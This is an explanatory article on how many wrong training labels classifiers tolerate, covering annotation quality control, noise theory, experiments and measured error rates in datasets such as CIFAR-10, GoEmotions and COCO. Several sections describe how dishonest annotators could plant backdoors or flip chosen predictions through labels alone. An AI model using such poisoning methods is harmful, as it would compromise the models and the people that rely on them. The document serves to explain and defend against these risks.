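# How Many Wrong Labels a Classifier Tolerates: Accuracy, Security and Fairness under Outsourced Annotation

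## The assumption that a few wrong labels do no harm

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. These examples make up the training set. Developers hold back a second labelled collection, the test set, to count how often the finished classifier's output matches the label. Many teams also keep a development set, or dev set, for comparing versions of the classifier during development.

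In symbols, a training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y its label, and training looks for a classifier f that makes the average loss small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ penalizes outputs that differ from the label and does not depend on the input's true class. If someone has labelled a picture of a dog "cat", training pushes f towards "cat" for that picture, with the same weight of 1/n as every correct pair. So wrong labels are not obviously harmless, but many people who build classifiers treat them as harmless when there are few. The usual measure of how many there are is the noise rate η, the share of training labels that are wrong.

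### How outsourced annotation works

Labelling by hand is slow, so organisations with many thousands of inputs often pay outside annotators to do it. The organisation collects and keeps the inputs, and the annotators look at them and return only labels.

The owner first decides who will do the labelling. *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, a post by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, about its labelling service, offers customers a choice of their own staff, specialist labelling vendors, or a public workforce on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The public workforce is large and cheap, but AWS concedes that it can be prone to errors. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), a study of what dishonest annotators could do, points out that anyone willing can join such an anonymous pool. Mechanical Turk workers labelled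 ImageNet, a well-known collection of more than 14 million images.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) compiles the recommended routine for annotating text datasets, and most of it applies to other kinds of data. The owner writes guidelines that explain when to apply each label, tests them in a small pilot, and sends the data to annotators in batches. Somebody evaluates each returned batch. If the labels fall short, the owner can retrain the annotators, clarify the guidelines, return the batch for correction or drop the weakest annotators.

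One way to control quality is to pay several workers to label the same item. AWS's *Annotation consolidation*, the manual page for the same service (which no longer takes new customers), gives a default of three workers per image for classification. The software estimates how each worker tends to answer and uses that to work out the most probable true class. Majority voting is far more common. Klie and colleagues found that dataset creators mostly settled disagreements that way, and that only three datasets reported combining labels with a probabilistic method.

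Majority voting can reduce labelling errors. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. This reduction depends on the errors being independent. If all three workers misread the guidelines in the same way, the majority label will be wrong too.

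The usual measures of agreement between annotators have the same weakness. Cohen's kappa, for instance, is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators sort images into ten equally common classes and agree on 91% of them, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.9, which looks excellent. Their kappa would be just as high if they shared a misunderstanding, so Klie and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels.

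Test questions avoid this problem because they compare an annotator's answers with known answers instead of a colleague's. The owner has experts label some items beforehand and mixes them into the ordinary work. An annotator who gets too many wrong goes back for training or loses the job. Some owners also set a similar qualification test before the paid work begins.

Finally, buyer and supplier can agree on an accuracy level. Digital Divide Data, an annotation vendor, reports that providers often advertise a single figure such as 99% or 99.5%. It adds that the figure means little unless both sides know how to measure it, and that a dataset with an excellent overall score can fail on a rare but safety-critical class.

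Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, show how to turn an agreed level into a decision. They borrow acceptance sampling, a method that the US military first used on deliveries of equipment. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, counts the wrong labels, and rejects the batch if the count exceeds a limit c. Four numbers fix the plan: an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, the risk α of rejecting an acceptable batch and the risk β of accepting an unacceptable one. With X for the number of errors in the sample, c and the sample size must satisfy

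- P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α when the batch has the acceptable error rate,
- P(X ≤ c) ≤ β when it has the unacceptable one.

In their "relaxed" plan, 2% wrong labels is acceptable and 5% is unacceptable, with α = 5% and β = 20%. Their strict plan uses 1% and 3%, with α = 1% and β = 10%. They chose these values as illustrations, so the values aren't evidence of what the industry as a whole demands. The plans do show what a written agreement on error levels looks like, in which some non-zero share of wrong labels counts as good work and every wrong label counts the same.

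### Evidence that people hold the assumption

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, states the assumption plainly and sets out to refute it. The paper describes companies that gather images from their own business and hire third parties to label them. This practice is "widely regarded as secure", according to the paper, because a few wrong labels have a negligible effect on the model's final performance, and because the known ways of planting a backdoor require an attacker who can alter the training images.

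A model with a backdoor has learned to give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a pattern or feature, such as a small patch of bright pixels in one corner of a photograph.

The researchers have some reason to present this belief as widespread, because they go on to challenge it by planting a backdoor through labels alone. A lecturer with no such reason also teaches the belief, or at least the half of it that concerns performance. In *Cleaning up incorrectly labeled data*, a lecture from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, he tells students that deep learning algorithms, which train many-layered neural networks, are "quite robust to random errors" in the training set. He says that if the errors are reasonably random, it is probably fine to leave them alone. He has seen many models trained on data with a few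 known mistakes, and says "usually it works okay".

The lecturer requires that the errors be close to random, the dataset large enough and the percentage of errors "not too high", but he doesn't quantify any of these conditions. As a counterexample, he says that if an annotator consistently labels white dogs as cats, the classifier will learn to call white dogs cats. His version of the assumption is therefore more careful than the one in the attack paper, but a student who remembers only the headline will miss these important conditions.

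*Labeling Errors Everywhere*, a newsletter item from the same company, similarly reports that in earlier research, training on a small percentage of incorrect labels did not hurt performance. Because both items come from one publisher, they count as one independent source, though an influential one.

Not everyone shares this assumption. The 2023 survey by Klie and colleagues starts from the conviction that accurate labels are crucial, and lists ways in which wrong ones mislead developers or weaken models. But in practice, many dataset creators don't check labels carefully. Of the 591 publications the researchers collected, 314 reported human annotation or validation, and they judged the quality management subpar in 30% of the works they assessed. This doesn't prove that the creators thought errors harmless, because checking costs money and some may not have had enough.

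### The reasoning in four premises

Spelled out, the case for accepting a few per cent of wrong labels from outsiders looks like this:

1. Training averages out errors that have no pattern.
2. Annotators' errors are few and have no pattern.
3. Test accuracy would reveal any harm that remained.
4. Someone who controls only the labels cannot plant a backdoor.

Correct labels push the classifier in a consistent direction, while patternless errors push it in scattered ones, so with enough data the consistent push should win. Researchers can use mathematics and experiments to study whether and when this averaging works. But no theorem about training can support the claim that annotators' errors have no pattern, because that claim is about people, not algorithms. In the white dogs example, averaging may work as expected and still give no protection, because that group of pictures has no correct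 labels to average against.

Owners rely on test accuracy as a check on their annotators. If the annotators are worse than expected, the score should drop and prompt the owner to investigate. The relevant score is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, correctly labelled test examples that the trained model gets right. Owners can't always measure it directly, because the test labels often come from the same annotators as the training labels.

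Ng (2022), in the practical textbook *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives the example of a cat detector with a measured error of 10% on its dev set. A manual check shows that 6% of those errors come from wrong labels. That is 0.6 percentage points out of 10, which Ng considers too little to worry about. Later the team brings the measured error down to 2%. The same 0.6 points now make up 30% of it, and Ng considers the labels worth fixing because the team can no longer tell whether the true error is nearer 1.4% or 2%. In both cases his test is whether wrong labels get in the way of choosing the better classifier, judged in this example by overall accuracy. *Cleaning up incorrectly labeled data* uses the same example and adds that a team may reasonably correct its dev and test sets and leave the much larger training set as it is.

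Overall accuracy can reveal some attacks but miss others, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Attacks that degrade a model across the board usually show up in standard performance metrics such as accuracy. Backdoors and attacks aimed at particular inputs affect only a small set of samples. An ordinary test set may contain few or none of those samples, so accuracy may barely change.

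The remaining premise, about backdoors, is supposed to deal with dishonest annotators rather than careless ones. It rests on how the first backdoor attacks worked. In the classic attack, which NIST dates to 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and then assigns the class to any image with the patch. Annotators who return only labels cannot add the patch. Jha and colleagues report a general belief that backdoors require corrupting both images and labels, and they warn that controlling the images can give owners a false sense of security. NIST says more loosely that such attacks require control of the training and testing data, which doesn't settle whether control of the labels would be enough.

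Even if the premise were true, it would not cover every attack, because a dishonest annotator may not want a backdoor. Jha and colleagues accept that an attacker can change a model's predictions on unaltered images by corrupting labels alone, and NIST calls label flipping an effective way to change predictions on a few chosen samples. Against that kind of attack, the owner can rely only on the test score, which a handful of wrong predictions hardly affects.

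### One thousand wrong labels in fifty thousand

If 1,000 labels are wrong in a training set of 50,000 images, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, the noise rate is η = 1,000/50,000 = 2%. CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs that researchers often use in experiments, has a training set of this size. Jha and colleagues used 1,000 as one of the limits on how many labels their attacker could change.

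Suppose first that a software fault picks 1,000 images at random and replaces each label with one of the other nine, also chosen at random. On average, 100 of the 5,000 images in each class get a wrong label, about 11 for each of the other classes. About 11 deer are then labeled "truck", while 4,900 are still labeled "deer". Wrong labels don't outnumber correct ones for any kind of picture, except by chance in some very small group.

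Now suppose that careless annotators hurried over blurred pictures and mixed up animals that look alike, and that one of them, like the lecturer, called white dogs cats. Say the set contains 200 white dogs, all labeled "cat". The noise rate for the whole set is still 2%, but it is at least 4% among dogs and 100% among white dogs. A test set of 10,000 images in the same proportions would contain 40 white dogs. A classifier that got them all wrong would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy, which a team could easily put down to chance.

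Finally, suppose somebody chose the errors. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 wrong labels in this set. Random errors will almost certainly have no particular structure, so an experiment with them shows the effect of a typical arrangement. An opponent can look for an unusual one, such as one in which all the relabelled images share some inconspicuous feature and receive the same new label.

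A buyer who asks how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate is asking for its tolerance, which is the largest noise rate η for which H(η, K) < ε. Here H(η, K) is the harm that errors of kind K cause at noise rate η, and ε is the level that the owner requires the harm to stay below. "Two per cent is fine" leaves K, H and ε unstated. The lecturer specifies K, since he is talking about errors close to random, and he implies that H is a loss of accuracy.

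A buyer can't learn from inspecting a sample whether the wrong labels in a batch are random, careless or deliberately chosen. Under the relaxed plan in the 2024 paper by Klie and colleagues, a batch with 2% wrong labels passes at least 95% of the time in all three cases. A buyer who treats careless errors like random ones is assuming that annotators' errors have no pattern. A buyer who ignores deliberately chosen errors must either trust the annotators or believe that wrong labels alone can't do serious damage and that the test score would show it if they did.

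## Random errors and why accuracy survives them

People accept a few per cent of wrong labels partly on the premise that training averages out errors that have no pattern. Researchers have studied this claim since the 1980s, and for random errors it holds well beyond a few per cent. With enough data, a classifier can learn the right answers even when nearly half of its labels are wrong if there are two classes, or nearly nine in ten if there are ten classes.

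### Why the best rule stays best

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) sets up the simplest version of the problem, with two classes. Inputs arrive at random, and each label is independently reversed with probability η. The learner sees only these noisy labels and must choose from a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct.

Their learner picks whichever rule disagrees with the fewest labels. To see why this works, take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a share e of all inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations:

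- the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η);
- the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η.

Adding the two gives the rule's disagreement rate:

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with more true errors also disagrees with more of the labels. The most accurate rule therefore still has the fewest disagreements. A perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, because it disagrees only where the label is wrong. At η = 1/2, all rules disagree equally often and the labels carry no information.

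Noise still shrinks the gap between how often a good rule and a worse one disagree with the labels. Suppose one rule is perfect and a rival is wrong on 10% of inputs. With clean labels, they disagree with the labels on 0% and 10% of inputs. With 5% noise the rates are 5% and 14%, which are still easy to tell apart. With 40% noise they are 40% and 42%, and a learner with few examples could easily pick the rival by chance.

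More data reduces random variation, since a rate measured on m examples typically differs from its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, so the learner must shrink the random variation by the same factor, which takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

| Noise rate η | Gap, relative to clean labels | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
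| 2% | 0.96 | 1.09 times |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The full bound has the same factor in it. With N candidate rules, the chosen rule has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 rules, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that comes to about 2,100 examples without noise, 2,600 at 5% noise and 53,000 at 40%. The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand, because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate among the rules.

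These ratios compare one method with itself at different noise rates. Somebody who knew that every label was correct could discard any rule that made a single mistake, and would need only about 100 examples in the same case. Part of the difference comes from a loose proof, since Laird's 1987 dissertation had already given a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The factor in η is harder to remove. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) shows that, for noise rates well above zero, the information a noisy example provides about the correct rule is at most proportional to (1 − 2η)², so every learning method needs more examples as η approaches one half.

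The less demanding method also fails as soon as labels can be wrong, because one bad label may eliminate the correct rule. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar example in which the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A simple learner starts with every possible condition and crosses out any that a positive example fails to meet. If a negative example is labeled positive, the learner may permanently cross out a condition that belongs in the rule. The chapter's remedy is to learn only from proportions in large samples. If a proportion p depends on the label, noise at rate η changes it to q = η + (1 − 2η)p, and the learner can recover p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

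These results assume that labelling errors are random and equally likely on every input. Angluin and Laird give a two-input example where the average noise rate is below one half, but errors are more common on one input than on the other, and a wrong rule fits the labels better than the correct one. Randomness matters too. As *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises the theory, learners can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random noise at any fixed rate below one half, but if an adversary chooses the corruptions, the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on any learner's error.

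### More than two classes

With K classes, symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly, so each of the K − 1 wrong classes receives a share η/(K − 1) of the labels. The true class keeps a share 1 − η. It remains the most frequent label as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which means η < (K − 1)/K.

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The limit is higher with ten classes because random errors are split among nine wrong labels, so the right label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong.

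Some inputs are ambiguous even without noise. A blurred digit might be a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cover this case too. If pₖ is the true probability of class k for some input, the probability that its noisy label is k works out as

qₖ = η/(K − 1) + (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) · pₖ

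Below the threshold, the factor in front of pₖ is positive, so the classes keep their order of probability and the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true class. With K = 2, the factor is again 1 − 2η. For ten classes, it is 0.98 at 2% noise and 0.94 at 5%, so a buyer with ten classes loses less than the table above suggests.

Priebe and colleagues conclude that a network trained on noisy labels, with no special precautions, approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Their theorem requires L₁-consistency, which means that the gap between the network's estimates of the probabilities qₖ and the true values, averaged over inputs, must shrink to zero as the training set grows without limit. Earlier work had established this for several kinds of network, but for networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples, consistency depends on a suitable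 starting point, step size and number of training steps. The theorem also does not specify how much data a given accuracy requires.

Priebe and colleagues didn't enforce the condition in their experiments. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and accuracy declined very slowly until the symmetric noise rate came near 90%. An earlier guarantee, for simple networks trained with early stopping, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)), or 2.8% for ten classes.

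The 90% limit holds only if the errors are spread across the other classes. When Priebe and colleagues gave all the wrong labels of each class to the next class, the limit fell to 50%. With two classes that have different, uncorrected noise rates α and β, the eventual error can be up to 1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2·max(α, β)) times the best possible, according to an older result they cite. For rates of 5% and 1%, that means up to about 9% more errors, so an unavoidable error of 10% could rise to as much as 10.9%.

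### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported the best-known experiment on the subject in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, five years before that theorem. They started with correctly labelled images and, for each one, added up to 100 images from the same collection with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They trained networks on this mixture and tested them on clean labels.

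A small image network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST when trained with 100 random labels for every correct one. A much deeper network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time. Simpler models did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to about 40% on MNIST at the highest ratio of random to correct labels.

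The MNIST figure is possible because the correct class still receives more labels than any other. Each original correct label is joined by 100 random ones, of which about ten are also correct, so about 11 of every 101 labels are correct. The correct class therefore gets 11/101 = 10.9% of the labels, while each wrong class gets 10/101 = 9.9%. The noise rate is 90/101 = 89.1%, just under the 90% threshold for ten classes.

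A lead of one percentage point is too small to reliably identify the correct label of a single image. Over 101 copies of the image, the correct label appears on average one more time than any particular wrong label, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. But a network learns from all the images of a digit together. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, and across all their copies the correct label leads by about 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 350.

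Rolnick and colleagues found the same averaging in the training procedure. Training computes an adjustment to the network from each example in a batch, then applies the average. Adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches should therefore make networks more robust, and they did. When the researchers replaced the random labels with their exact average effect, which amounts to using an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

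The network needed more data at higher dilutions. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels at a dilution of ten to one and about 10,000 at fifty to one. The whole training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, about 23 times as many. The inverse-square rule from the two-class case predicts nearly the same increase. At a dilution of α to one, the correct label's lead is 1/(1 + α), so the data needed should grow as (1 + α)², which gives an increase of (51/11)², or about 21.5 times.

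Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured certain classes. With twenty noisy labels per correct one, they skewed the wrong labels, in separate tests, towards the classes that networks most often confuse with the true class, the classes least often confused with it, and classes picked at random. Accuracy stayed close to the level for evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. In all these tests the errors depended on the true class, not on the individual image, and the researchers stress that they studied only non-adversarial noise.

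Their design also differs from buying labels because it keeps every correct label in the training set and adds wrong ones, whereas an annotator's mistake replaces a correct label. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding noisy ones. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, tested replacement directly by changing a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training labels to random wrong ones and training a standard image network from scratch. Clean accuracy was 83.3% with no added errors, 80.4% at 20% noise, 73.0% at 40% and 27.3% at 80%. The last figure is far below what the theorem allows with unlimited data, which shows how much these results depend on having enough data.

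The loss is tiny at the error rates buyers usually accept. If accuracy falls linearly between 0% and 20% noise, the 1,000 random errors among 50,000 images from the earlier example would lower it by about 0.3 percentage points. In this experiment, accuracy across repeated runs on identical data had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so an owner who trained the network once would be unlikely to notice the drop.

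### Networks that memorise the errors

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a network can fit every label it has seen. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of image collections with random ones and found that standard networks could still memorize the training sets. The random labels had no relation to the images, so the networks could only guess on new images. A model that fits its training set perfectly, wrong labels included, interpolates it. Since networks can interpolate pure noise, it is odd that some wrong labels don't ruin their accuracy.

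Accuracy survives random errors partly because the network learns the common pattern before it learns the wrong labels. Early in training, most examples in a batch adjust the network in similar ways, so it picks up what they share first. An example's influence depends on how far the network's output is from that example's label. Once the network confidently classifies pictures of deer as "deer", the correctly labelled deer have almost no influence, but a deer labelled "truck" has nearly the maximum. From then on, the wrong labels dominate training, and the network starts to learn them one by one.

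Szczecina and colleagues first limited training to ten passes through the data, roughly the point at which overfitting began with the original labels. When they extended it to 100 passes, the test accuracy of the networks trained from scratch peaked, then dropped sharply as the networks fitted the wrong labels. Stopping early is therefore a simple defence against random errors, though the owner needs some trustworthy labels to see when accuracy has peaked.

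The other reason is that a memorised error may affect very few inputs. If each wrong label spoils the answer for a share v of all possible inputs, n training examples with a noise rate of η add at most ηn·v to the error. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, also interpolates. Each of its n examples determines the answer for about 1/n of all inputs, so its extra error is about ηn · (1/n) = η. With 1,000 wrong labels in 50,000, that means extra errors on about 2% of inputs. If a different model confined the effect of each wrong label to one input in ten million, the same 1,000 labels would add errors on at most 0.01% of inputs.

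Statisticians call the second outcome benign overfitting. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that it can occur in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data. The data must vary in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, and these directions must far outnumber the examples. The fitted weights can then absorb the errors along those directions, where they are unlikely to affect predictions for new inputs.

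Deep networks have no such general guarantee, and the sharp drop that Szczecina and colleagues observed after long training was clearly not benign. Even where overfitting is benign for accuracy, the small spoiled regions remain, and an attacker who can nudge an input into one of them can exploit it.

### When random errors ruin a classifier

Angluin and Laird's result applies to a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They also proved that finding this rule is NP-complete, even when the candidate rules are very simple, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Practical methods usually minimise a smoother penalty instead, and with some penalties random errors can severely reduce accuracy.

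Boosting, the classic case, combines many weak rules into a weighted vote F(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + …, where each hᵢ gives a score between −1 and 1. The sign of F(x) determines the predicted class. Each label y is +1 or −1, so y·F(x) is positive when the vote agrees with the label, and a function φ of this product sets the penalty. AdaBoost, the best-known version, uses φ(z) = e^(−z). This penalty, like those of several other boosting methods, is a convex potential function, meaning a smooth, convex function that never rises as y·F(x) increases.

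Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that for any penalty that is a convex potential function, and any noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a learning problem on which minimising the penalty under random noise gives no worthwhile accuracy. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) states the theorem in this form.

For example, suppose a spam filter has just two weak rules and, to keep the arithmetic short, all the emails are spam.

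| Kind of email | Share of emails | Score from rule 1 | Score from rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Faint | 25% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Misleading | 50% | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Rule 1 is positive on every email, so it classifies every email correctly on its own. With clean labels, minimizing AdaBoost's penalty also gives a classifier that gets every email right, because a large enough weight on rule 1 brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

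When 5% of the labels are reversed at random, some obvious emails have wrong labels. An obvious email has a vote of v₁, so the penalty when its label is wrong is e^(v₁), which grows very quickly and keeps v₁ at about 1.6. Rule 1 then adds only 0.03 to the vote on the other emails, so their votes depend mostly on rule 2. Each unit of v₂ adds 0.10 to the vote on faint emails and subtracts only 0.02 from the vote on misleading ones, so raising v₂ lowers the average penalty until v₂ reaches about 6.2. The vote on misleading emails is then 0.02 × 1.6 − 0.02 × 6.2, or about −0.09. The filter lets all the misleading emails through, and its accuracy is 50%.

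More data wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the exact proportions. The 1988 derivation still holds. Rule 1 alone disagrees with 5% of the noisy labels and the weighted vote disagrees with 50%, so a learner that chose the option with the fewest disagreements would have correctly chosen Rule 1.

The theorem concerns a specially constructed problem, but boosting has trouble with ordinary data as well. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) calls AdaBoost's sensitivity to random errors well documented, and reports experiments in which a non-convex penalty handles them better. Kalai and Servedio built a booster that can bring its error down to about the noise rate. They also proved that no efficient booster that treats its weak rules as black boxes can do better, if one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography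 depends).

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) points out that the fragility could come from the penalty, the algorithm or their combination. Priebe and colleagues note that AdaBoost tolerates very high levels of symmetric noise if it stops early and has a rich enough supply of weak rules. In the spam example, adding a third rule that gives a score of 1 to every email that rule 1 favours would repair the filter. The usual penalty for training deep networks is also convex in the final scores, but they seldom fail in this way, perhaps because they build their own features during training.

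### Starting from a pretrained model

Many developers now build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on their own labelled examples. A fine-tuned model needs fewer labels to learn the pattern than one trained from scratch, so one would expect it to tolerate random errors better.

For images the expectation is partly right. When Szczecina and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, 20% noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 87.3%, a slightly smaller loss than when training from scratch. At 80% noise, accuracy fell to 33.7%. A network first trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, a stage that wrong labels can't affect, lost just as little at 20% noise and still reached 57.2% at 80%.

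Noisy labels can also be better than none. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions that can classify pictures without further training. Methods that adapted CLIP with unreliable labels while guarding against the errors beat the unadapted model.

Text models show more variation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after reversing some of the training labels. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

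| Labels reversed | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

At 20% label noise, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points of accuracy. At 40%, where the two-class theory requires 25 times the data, they lost 9 to 37 points. Typing mistakes in the reviews, at the same three rates, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

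The individual scores may be imprecise. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels reversed than with none, most likely because results vary by a point or more from run to run. The models are also small by 2026 standards, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and the study didn't test noise rates below 20%. A loss of a few points at 20% suggests a very small loss at 2%, but that is an extrapolation.

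The paper also cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a small set of added weights is more robust than changing the whole model, supposedly because there is less room to memorise errors. Its own table doesn't clearly support this. Qwen2, fine-tuned through added weights, fell much further than GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned in full, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Another study it cites found that BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label errors but lost a good deal of accuracy from realistic errors that depended on the text.

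## The errors real annotators make

The results for random errors help a buyer only if annotators' errors are few and have no pattern. Researchers have tested both conditions by relabelling well-known datasets. Error rates range from a fraction of a per cent to about 40%, and the errors usually have a pattern.

### Error rates in well-known datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model's predictions to flag the labels most likely to be wrong. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

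The ten error rates average 3.3% and range from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model hadn't flagged. But these rates use a broad definition of a wrong label, which includes examples on which the workers couldn't agree and pictures that show both the labelled object and another one. A stricter count includes only examples where most workers chose the model's predicted label over the original.

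| Test set | Wrong labels, broad count | Wrong labels, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 5.85% | 3.18% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.83% | 2.86% |

The two counts differ most for the film reviews. The workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews with supposedly wrong labels, so many of those reviews may be hard to call positive or negative.

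A buyer of crowd labels can't assume an error rate of a few per cent without measuring it. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then compared their answers with the published labels. Three workers labelled each image, at three cents for every ten images, and the researchers didn't use the correct labels to accept or reject anyone's work. Between 17% and 18% of the individual labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image and chose among 100 classes, 40% were wrong. The images in both datasets are only 32 pixels wide, and a buyer with sharper images and test questions should do better.

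### Two high figures and where they come from

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites label error rates for two well-known datasets, 30% for a sample of Google's emotions dataset and up to 37% for MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced the emotions dataset, which contains 58,000 Reddit comments sorted into 27 emotions or "neutral", and described the annotations as high-quality. According to The Next Web (2022), Google sent the comments to an outside company for labelling.

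The 30% comes from a blog post by Surge AI, a company that sells labelling. Surge asked its own annotators whether the original emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and found strong errors in 308. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether Surge's annotators were right, since emotions often have no single correct label and the company had a commercial interest in finding errors.

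Some of its examples are hard to dispute, though. The original raters labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food as love. Surge AI points out that these raters were native English speakers from India, who saw each comment without the discussion around it. It argues that many didn't know American slang, politics or Reddit jokes.

The COCO figure is harder to assess. Adebayo and colleagues take the total of 273,834 errors from a 2022 blog post by Edwin Murdoch, without describing how he counted them. What he counted as an error matters a great deal, because COCO's annotators had to find and outline every object as well as name it. Singh, Yadav and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of these outlines and found imprecise boundaries and unmarked objects as well as wrong names.

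*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026) separates these errors by recounting the objects in 5,000 COCO images. Annotators searched the images again and drew a box around each object, and then at least eleven people named the class of each boxed object. The researchers compared the result with the 36,781 original boxes, once for all objects and once for only those that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class at least 80% of the annotators agreed on.

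| Error, as a share of the original boxes | All objects | Large, clear objects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Badly placed box | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong class | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The errors add up to about 66% in one column and 17% in the other. Murdoch's 37% lies between them, so it is plausible under some definition, but the recount doesn't confirm it. Even the number of missing boxes is uncertain. Experts who reviewed a sample of the images estimated that the original annotators had missed 13.1% of the visible objects, which would mean about 15 missing boxes for every 100 original ones, not 44.

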